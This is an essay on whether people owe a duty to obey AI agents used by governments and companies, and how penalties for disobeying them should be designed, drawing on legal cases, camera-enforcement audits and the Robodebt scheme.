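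A defender of Raz could answer that his independence condition covers this case, because people should run their own finances. The answer works less well for the stubble fires, where a mistake could burn down somebody else's barn. Even there, having an excellent weather app would not give a neighbour the right to issue orders. The essay *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes the related criticism that the normal justification thesis is the wrong test for a democratic government. A government that lost an election could not justify staying in office by proving that it made better decisions than the winner.

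Stone and Mittelstadt are equally critical of treating public approval as proof of legitimacy. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came to light. Automated systems are especially likely to receive undeserved approval, because people get used to services they rely on every day and tend to see computers as objective. Surveys can therefore show whether people accept an agent's decisions, but not whether they should.

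Unlike Stone and Mittelstadt, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, deliberately uses "legitimacy" to mean that the public recognises a power as rightful. Good performance isn't enough for legitimacy in this sense either, since an AI system could work perfectly and still cause a political crisis if people didn't accept anyone's right to run it. Abiri's sense helps predict whether an agency can govern without constant resistance. But a duty to obey requires legitimacy in Stone and Mittelstadt's sense, because mistakenly trusting an agent doesn't create a duty to obey it.

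Stone and Mittelstadt argue that institutions buying software must justify their power again only when the software gives power to someone new or changes what the power can do. COMPAS did both, by giving its developer influence over whom courts detain and by making judges' reasons harder to follow. On this test, an office that automates a fixed late-filing penalty probably needs no new justification, but it needs one if it lets a supplier's agent decide what to demand.

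### Consent

People who freely agree to follow someone's instructions are still running their own lives. Stone and Mittelstadt note that consent must be informed, and that the person must have a reasonable alternative. It has always been difficult to justify obedience to states this way, because hardly anyone has agreed to obey them. John Locke thought that people consented tacitly by living in a country. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on board, although he was carried onto the ship asleep and would drown if he left.

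Consent is an even less plausible basis for a duty to obey government AI agents. A claimant can't take her case to a rival benefits office, and she can't consent to software she doesn't know about.

The argument from consent works better for companies than for governments, because a customer who dislikes a music service's agent can cancel the subscription. But it fails if every bank in the country uses similar software, or if the only one that doesn't is 100 miles away. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so consent is weakest for those who most need protection. They conclude that consent can at best justify low-risk systems. Consent is also limited in scope, since someone who agrees that a payment app may ask for information hasn't agreed to everything its agent might ask.

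### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it to the other members to follow its rules in turn. By this argument, drivers who get home safely because others stop at red lights should stop too. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists fairness and reciprocity among the grounds philosophers have given for a duty to obey.

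Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, objected in 1974 with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, which each resident runs for one day a year. A resident who has enjoyed listening from the window doesn't obviously have to give up a day when their turn comes. Simmons distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. People receive much of what a state provides, such as national defence, whether they want it or not.

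Even if the fair play argument succeeds, it supports only a duty to bear a fair share. A taxpayer may owe it to other taxpayers to pay what the law requires, but not the extra £300 that an agent has added by mistake. Fair play gives better support to reasonable checks, because if nobody had to show bank statements, honest claimants would bear the cost of other people's fraud. But an agent that checks one district ten times as often as another, without good reason, is not sharing the burden fairly.

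Companies have a weaker claim, because customers already pay for what they receive and the profit goes to the owners. Fair play can still apply between customers. When a bike-share app tells a rider to leave the bicycle at a particular rack, the rider should usually do so because the next person needs to find it. The rider owes this to the other riders, so the duty would not cover an instruction that only helped the company sell advertising.

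### Democratic authorisation

Voting gives people a share in decisions they would otherwise only have to obey. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about this approach. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about questions such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. Shared general principles can't settle such questions, but a vote can give each person equal influence over the answer. Voters don't have to design the software. Legislatures could set the conditions for using automated systems, as they already do for insurers without deciding anyone's premium.

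Engel writes that German constitutional law strictly traces public power back to voters. The state needs a statute to interfere with someone's freedom or property, and its officials must owe their posts to a government that parliament chose. Neither an AI agent nor the company that built it holds such a post. German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise public power, for instance because of their expertise, but each exception needs a justification.

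For a state, the argument is weakest when an agent does something the legislature never considered. When the British Parliament allowed computers to make benefit decisions in 1998, it didn't vote on agents that choose their own demands. Authorisation also means less to people who can't vote, such as many migrants, who may depend heavily on automated visa decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt admit that the rich have more influence than the poor in every real democracy. They conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees, which suggests the duty to obey may be stronger in some countries than in others.

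People may also value votes mainly for the results. Engel reports a laboratory experiment in which participants paid part of their earnings as a tax to a charity. They could spend money to gain more say over which charity received it, and those with more say were more willing to pay the tax. But they mostly wanted to steer the money to causes they liked. If this is typical, voters might give up some influence in return for an agent that made better decisions. That preference would not settle whether the agent was entitled to decide.

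Democratic authorisation is the weakest ground for a duty to obey a company's AI agent. A law that lets an insurer sell policies doesn't oblige customers to obey the insurer beyond what they agreed to. Customers in one country also don't vote on the rules that another country's parliament sets for its companies. Companies can copy public institutions, as Meta did when it set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. Abiri argues that such procedures can improve how a company uses its power but can't explain why it should have that power. An employer could go further by letting workers vote on the rules that its scheduling agent follows, which would give the agent's instructions some democratic support.

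### Opacity and the duty to explain

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. When governments rely on systems that people can't follow, he argued, citizens lose the ability to take part in decisions about their own lives, even if the results are good.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines a government because it leads to violations of the public's rights and the government's obligations, not because it is wrong in itself. Volkov argues that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so critics of rule by algorithm need another argument. The reply has some force in the case of an imaginary state with no human rulers. But a tax office that uses an agent has the same obligations as before, so Danaher's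 objection still applies there.

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) bases the objection on power. When some people govern others, they put freedom and equality at risk, so they need legitimate procedures and proper authority. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to check that those in power have both. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person whose case they decided. Keeping a system secret breaches this duty even if every decision is correct.

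One objection to Lazar's requirement is that no one can explain each output of a system with billions of internal settings, and nobody demands a neurological account of a judge. As more practical substitutes, Abiri suggests that an agency could publish stable principles about what its system will and won't do, send short letters of reasons after serious decisions, and offer a prompt second look. This would meet much of Lazar's requirement, because people need to check whether an office has the right to decide and follows proper procedures. They would still need trustworthy error rates, perhaps from an independent auditor. If an agency refuses to provide even this much, people have little reason to accept its instructions on trust.

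### Someone to bear the decision

Susienka argues that accuracy and explanations aren't enough when a judge sentences a defendant to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that could save a patient's life. Somebody should "bear the moral weight" of such a decision, which requires endorsing it as right for this particular person and understanding what it will do to them. AI can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. In Susienka's view, handing such a decision to AI fails to respect the person it concerns, even if experts would have decided the same way. It also weakens the moral capacities of the people who hand it over.

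Adding an official who rarely overrides the system may not help, because that person may end up only taking the blame for its errors.

One reply is that human institutions often fail this test too. A defendant whose case takes four minutes in a crowded court gets little recognition. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best available option, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge. She limits the argument to high-stakes decisions within relationships such as those between judges and defendants, which presumably excludes parking fines, and leaves it to the public to decide exactly where the limits lie.

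Her argument shows that a person can have a serious complaint about a correct decision, but it doesn't follow that they may ignore the decision. A parent who loses custody of a child through an automated ruling has good reason to insist that a judge hear the case. If the ruling was necessary to protect the child, the parent should still comply in the meantime.

### Officials who can refuse

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is more worried about what happens inside the government. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, delay policies they oppose and demand justifications, which makes it harder for anyone to use the state's power hastily or tyrannically. He thinks software removes this resistance, writing that "An algorithm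 will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". Livermore doesn't think isolated workers clicking "approve" are enough, and he wants to keep institutions in which people can really disagree.

Livermore accepts that some tasks suit algorithms. Albania's plan to let Diella choose public contractors may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem, although even contracts can be a way of sharing political power. One objection is that friction also protects bad practices, because officials can delay a civil rights law as easily as an unjust order, and claimants have to wait while officials argue. But a slow benefits office usually does less damage than a fast one carrying out an unlawful policy, as Robodebt showed.

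In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building some of the resistance to unlawful orders into the software. AI agents acting for a government should obey their principals only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The alternative is "AI henchmen", which would follow the law only when breaking it might get their principals into trouble. The risk of prison or damages gives human officials a reason to hesitate before breaking the law, but it would not deter an AI henchman.

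Their example is a prisoner whose eyesight will be permanently damaged unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If the warden were an AI agent, it would not be a "person" he could sue. The state might be immune, and the staff would have acted in good faith on a forged note, so he could be left with no compensation from anyone.

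O'Keefe and colleagues consider a ban on government AI agents instead. They take no firm position, but doubt that a ban would generally be best, because agents could improve public services and governments may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI systems or to keep up with foreign rivals. They also admit that developers don't know how to guarantee that an agent will follow the law, even when its principal wants it to.

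A law-following agent would provide only part of the friction Livermore wants to keep. It would refuse to forge the doctor's note, but it would carry out a cruel policy that was lawful, which a human official might have resisted. It would also depend on someone's reading of the law. The department treated Robodebt as lawful for years, and an agent that trusted its view would probably have kept sending the letters. Staff inside Centrelink did object, although their complaints didn't stop the scheme. If an office replaces those staff with agents that never object to an order that looks lawful, the person who receives the order may be the only one left who can refuse.

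## When refusing an AI agent should be punished

Someone who ignores an AI agent's instruction may already face a penalty, but usually for something other than disobeying the agent.

### What a penalty punishes

Suppose a robot in Hangzhou tells a rider to put on a helmet and the rider carries on without one. If the police then fine the rider, the fine is for breaking the traffic law. The rider would owe it even if the robot had been switched off, because the robot's recording is only evidence.

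Suppose a tax office's software issues a valid assessment and the taxpayer doesn't pay by the due date. A late-payment penalty punishes the taxpayer for ignoring a determination. Tax laws already contain such penalties, and if a statute lets a computer make the assessment, they apply as if an officer had made it. Without such a statute, the legislature needs to decide who may assess tax, and a new offence wouldn't help.

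A rule against disobeying an AI agent would add something only when the person has broken no other law and ignored no determination. For example, a driver with a green light might ignore a robot's instruction to stop, or a claimant who is entitled to every payment might not send the bank statements an agent asked for. Neither has done anything wrong unless the instruction itself created a duty. The driver would not be guilty under current law in Britain, California or China, where the offence of disobeying an officer requires a human officer.

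Legislatures can deal with the claimant without making it an offence to disobey software. In Britain, a taxpayer who ignores a formal information notice can owe £300, but a tax officer has to issue the notice. If an agent drafted the notice and an officer adopted it, the existing penalty would apply. A new offence would therefore matter mainly for orders given on the spot, when no official has time to adopt them.

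Companies can't create offences, but they can put charges in their contracts. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed the two-hour limit at an English retail park by nearly an hour. Cameras recorded his number plate, and the operator demanded £85. The UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces and the sum was not out of proportion to it. Signs in the car park stated the charge, so the ruling wouldn't help a company whose agent made up a charge afterwards.

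### Orders that anyone may ignore

A stop signal protects people only if drivers must obey it. Pedestrians who see a robot stopping traffic may step out without looking, so a driver who ignores it can make the crossing more dangerous than it would be with no robot. Tax and benefits offices have a similar problem if people can ignore requests for records without penalty.

Human officers are also scarce. In the Australian state of Queensland, AI checks photographs from roadside cameras for drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts. It made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). If people made those assessments at five seconds each, the work would take about 160 full-time staff a year.

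It is less certain that the penalties work. Smy's *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* reports that an audit of similar cameras in the state of Victoria could not determine whether they had improved road safety. The auditors also found poor record-keeping, so the cameras may have helped without anyone being able to show it. California has a better rule for its speed cameras. After 18 months, a city must generally stop using a camera that hasn't reduced speeding at its location, unless the city redesigns the street to slow traffic.

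### Nobody to reason with

A driver can tell a police officer that the passenger is in labour, and the officer can wave the car through. An AI agent may understand the explanation but have no power to make an exception. If disobeying such an agent were an offence, the driver would have to break the law to get through and explain afterwards.

Mistakes also spread further, because a faulty program gives the same wrong order to everybody. Queensland's camera system gave 1,842 drivers double the proper penalty points over 22 months, which led to at least 121 suspensions, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*. The drivers had committed offences, but a human error in the program's design doubled their points, Mulach explains in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*. Officials had looked at the photographs only to decide whether there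 had been an offence.

A mistake like that is even worse when the offence is disobedience, because people who rightly refuse a wrong order would be guilty until somebody found the mistake. People may also not know that they have received an order if the agent words it like a friendly reminder.

These objections are strongest against agents that choose their own demands, and weaker against a robot with a few fixed gestures that every driver has learned. A legislature could reasonably punish people for ignoring such a robot's stop gesture, as it does for ignoring a red light, without creating a separate penalty for ignoring an agent's improvised instructions.

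### Leaving the penalty to a human

A compromise is to let the agent give the order and record the refusal, but let only a human impose the penalty. Hangzhou's robots already work this way, and so do Queensland's cameras. In 2024, Queensland's AI passed 2.7 million assessments to reviewers at the company that runs the cameras, and officials at the state revenue office then checked the possible offences that remained. The state issued 114,000 fines, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, or about one for every 24 of those assessments. The company deliberately sends doubtful cases to its reviewers, and one photograph can produce several assessments, so this ratio isn't the AI's error rate. At five seconds per assessment, the first human check would need only about two full-time staff, so a shortage of officers is a poor reason to skip it.

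The United States has a rule like this, with a large exception. Under section 6751 of the tax code, the IRS normally can't impose a penalty unless the supervisor of the person proposing it approves in writing. The rule doesn't cover penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". The National Taxpayer Advocate (2024), an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, reported that the agency imposes the significant majority of its penalties electronically.

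The exception seems to exist because a computer exercises no discretion, according to TaxProf Blog's *Lesson from the Tax Court* (2023). That makes sense for a fixed late-filing penalty. But in *Walquist v Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court applied the exception to software that had processed a couple's return, added a penalty for understating their tax and sent the notice without human involvement. *Walquist Harms the Poor* (2021) criticises the ruling for its effect on poor taxpayers, who are less likely to have an adviser to answer the agency's letters.

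Answering matters because it can bring in a human. In a case Tax Notes published as *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, a taxpayer didn't reply to an IRS letter, so a computer program set the penalty and no supervisor had to approve it. The penalty was for intentionally disregarding filing rules. Deciding whether someone acted intentionally takes judgement, and an unanswered letter is weak evidence of intent.

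Britain's new penalties for fraud against public bodies involve officials at more stages. Under the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Civil Penalties Code of Practice* (2026), a suspect receives a notice and can respond, ask a senior officer to review the decision, and appeal to a tribunal. The authority imposes the penalty only after the review, or once the suspect has passed up the chance to ask for one, according to its *Penalties factsheet*. This would be too slow for a parking fine, but it is a good model for penalties that could ruin someone.

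### What a human check would correct

Suppose an agency's software sends 100,000 penalty notices and 2% of them are wrong. One in ten wrongly accused people appeals, and 90% of those appeals succeed. In an alternative system, an official reviews every case before imposing a penalty and catches 70% of the errors. People who are still wrongly penalized can appeal, and they appeal and succeed at the same rates.

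| | Appeals only | Human review, then appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notices | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 0 | 1,400 |
| Wrongly accused people who appeal | 200 | 60 |
| Successful appeals | 180 | 54 |
| Wrong penalties that remain | 1,820 | 546 |

Appeals alone correct 180 of the 2,000 errors, or 9%. The human review leads to 1,454 corrections in all, and appeals alone would match that only if about 81% of the wrongly accused appealed. Simpler forms might raise the appeal rate from 10% to 30%, but probably not to 81%.

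If each review takes ten minutes and an official costs £30 an hour, reviewing every case costs £500,000. The reviews prevent 1,274 wrong penalties, at about £392 each. This is hard to justify on money alone for a £50 fine, because the agency would spend nearly eight times what it saved people. It is cheap when the penalty is £2,000 or the loss of a driving licence.

The assumption that reviewers catch 70% of errors is optimistic, given that Polish employment staff changed fewer than one result in 100. If reviewers caught only 10%, they would prevent 182 wrong penalties at a cost of about £2,750 each.

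For small fines, checking a sample may be better value. Reviewing 1,000 random notices would cost £5,000, and the official would expect to find 14 of the 20 errors among them. If most of the 14 have the same cause, the agency can correct everyone affected at once. The sample would be less useful if the errors were unrelated.

### Defences

British law imposes strict liability for some minor offences, such as speeding, so a driver who honestly misreads the speedometer is still guilty. Courts are less willing to accept strict liability for serious offences. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher who had let a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Canada's Supreme Court took a middle course in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), allowing defendants to avoid conviction for many regulatory offences by proving that they took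 reasonable care. That defence would suit people who refuse an AI agent better than strict liability, because they cannot look up the agent's demands in advance as drivers can look up speed limits.

British tax law has a similar defence, called reasonable excuse. Christine Perrin thought she had filed her tax return online because the system had given her a submission receipt number, but there were more steps to complete. When she tried again, she filled in the return for the wrong year. In the Upper Tribunal's *Christine Perrin v HMRC* (2018), the judges held that an honest belief is an excuse only if it is reasonable for someone with the taxpayer's experience, in the taxpayer's situation. For example, someone who sincerely believes a friend in the pub who says tax returns have been abolished is unlikely to have a reasonable excuse. Perrin lost because she took about two months to correct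 the return after another letter from the tax authority. The judges also said that the authority must first prove the facts that make a penalty due.

A fair rule on disobeying AI agents would need at least five defences, and courts already accept something like most of them.

People should have a defence if they had no fair notice of what an AI agent required, for example because the notice went to an old address or because they couldn't tell which cyclist a robot was addressing. In *Lambert v California* (1957), a woman had broken a Los Angeles rule that people with serious convictions must register with the police. The US Supreme Court overturned her conviction because nothing had alerted her to the duty. The judges in *Perrin* likewise rejected the idea that ignorance of the law can never be an excuse.

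**Reasonable suspicion that the instruction was fake.** McNeill, in *Is a genuine belief reasonable excuse for missing deadlines*, mentions a taxpayer who mistakes a real email from the tax authority for a scam. Under the test in *Perrin*, whether this mistake is a reasonable excuse would depend on the circumstances. A taxpayer who received a text with a link and a 48-hour deadline, and then couldn't get through to the office, has a good excuse. The excuse should last only until the office confirms the message, after which the taxpayer has to act without unreasonable delay.

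Some legal duties don't apply when a person cannot comply. A British information notice requires only documents that the person has or can get. In *Burns v Bidder* (1967), an English court held that drivers whose brakes suddenly fail through no fault of their own are not guilty of failing to give way at a pedestrian crossing.

**Danger.** In *R v Willer* (1986), a man drove onto a pavement to escape a gang that was threatening him and his passengers. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for reckless driving. If a robot orders a driver to stop and the lorry behind is going too fast to brake, the driver should have the same protection for ignoring the order.

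If a human official and an AI agent give conflicting orders, a person should be safe in following the human. For example, a driver should not be punished for ignoring a robot's signal to stop when a constable is waving the car through. In *Cox v Louisiana* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because police had told the demonstrators they could gather across the street from it. The simplest rule is that the human's order prevails, just as a Chinese traffic officer's directions already prevail over the lights.

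### Designing the sanctions

*CA AB645*, a California law, lets six cities try out speed cameras under strict conditions. A city may send only warnings for the first 60 days, and again for 60 days when it adds cameras on new streets. After that, a driver's first offence in the city still brings only a warning if the car was 11 to 15 miles per hour over the limit. Warnings work well when people haven't been clearly told what is required, because they learn it before they are punished. Warnings also give the city time to find faults in the system. They are less suitable for disobedience that could kill someone the first time.

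The same law limits fines to between $50 and $500, depending on the speed, and doesn't allow penalty points. New York City can charge a car's owner at most $50 for a speed camera offence, plus up to $25 for not responding, under the New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply* (2025). Caps are the best protection against mass error, since 2,000 wrong fines would cost people $100,000 at $50 each but $10 million at $5,000 each. New York also treats not responding as an admission, which is tolerable when a person can lose at most $75, but Robodebt did the same with debts of thousands of dollars.

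Agencies can also wait to collect a penalty until any appeal is decided. Under the British law that applied to Perrin, people who appeal a late-filing penalty don't have to pay it until the tribunal has decided. Californians can ask for a free first review of a speed camera notice, but must pay before they get a hearing unless they show that they can't afford to, according to the law's text on FindLaw. If they win, the city must refund them within 30 days. Some people would appeal just to delay payment, but they would gain little by delaying a $50 fine, and charging interest to those who lose would remove the incentive on larger ones.

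Refunds should carry interest too, because a person may have borrowed to pay. The British tax authority pays interest on refunds, but since April 2025 it has paid one percentage point below the Bank of England's base rate and charged four points above it on late tax. There is little reason for the rates to differ when the agency's own software caused the overpayment.

None of these measures costs an agency much when it sends out wrong demands. Americans can sue for up to $1 million if an IRS "officer or employee" recklessly or intentionally breaks tax law while collecting a tax, and up to $100,000 for negligence. It is unclear whether this covers a mistake that software made with no employee involved. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability when agencies use AI, including AI bought from suppliers. California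 has done this for driverless taxis. Local authorities will be able to fine the companies up to $10,000 if a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

British companies are less able to avoid liability by blaming their software. Lisa Ferguson sued British Gas for harassment because it kept sending her bills and threats after she had moved to another supplier, despite her complaints. The company argued that she should not have taken computer-generated letters as seriously as letters from a person, according to Mondaq's *A Warning To Anyone Involved In Debt Recovery*. In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument and let her claim go ahead. Local authorities could also prosecute a company for wrongful debt collection that amounts to harassment, according to CPAG, a British anti-poverty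 charity.

If the agency with 100,000 notices had to pay £100 to everyone it wrongly penalised, the payments would discourage it from looking for errors. If it relied on appeals, it would pay only the 180 people who won, or £18,000, and each error it found itself would cost it another £100. The payments would work better if an independent auditor checked a sample each year and the agency paid according to the estimated number of errors. Taxpayers would ultimately fund the payments, but the money would come out of the agency's budget. California deals with another bad incentive by forbidding cities to pay camera suppliers for each ticket.

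### Refusing on grounds of conscience

Some people will refuse openly and on principle. Henry David Thoreau spent a night in a Massachusetts jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico. Courts rarely accept conscience as an excuse for breaking a law that applies to everyone. In *United States v Lee* (1982), the US Supreme Court made an Amish employer pay social security taxes that his faith forbade, reasoning that the tax system could not function if people could opt out on religious grounds. Legislatures sometimes create narrow exemptions, such as the British one that lets Sikhs who wear turbans ride motorcycles without helmets.

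Someone who refuses to deal with an AI agent usually has a different objection from Thoreau's. Thoreau didn't want to pay his tax at all, whereas this person may be willing to pay, or to show bank statements, but only to a human.

Whether refusing an AI agent counts as an act of conscience depends on the reason. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal held that discrimination law protects a philosophical belief only if, among other things, it is genuine, serious and more than an opinion based on current information. The view that software makes too many mistakes is that kind of opinion, because better software could change it. The belief that only a human may judge another human, however accurate the machine, might pass the test. Unlike a dislike of chatbots, Susienka's argument that someone must bear the moral weight of a grave decision is a serious version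 of this belief.

Even a sincere believer can't normally stop a government from using software. In *Bowen v Roy* (1986), a Native American father believed that the use of a social security number would harm his daughter's spirit. The US Supreme Court held that religious freedom did not entitle him to dictate how the government ran its internal records. But having to use a computer yourself is a greater imposition. Britain requires most businesses to file value added tax returns electronically, but exempts members of religious groups whose beliefs rule it out. In 2013 a tribunal applied the exemption to a beekeeping couple in Cornwall who avoided computers because of their faith.

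An agency could let people ask for a human official without giving a reason, so that it wouldn't have to judge anyone's sincerity. If 5% of the 100,000 recipients asked, and each case took an official half an hour, this would cost £75,000, much less than reviewing every case. The duty and a reasonable deadline would still apply, so a person who also ignored the human official could face the ordinary penalty. Someone who stayed silent would have less protection, because the agency can't tell a principled refusal from a lost letter. On the road, drivers who object to taking orders from a robot should still stop and object afterwards, because a human officer couldn't reach the junction in two seconds.
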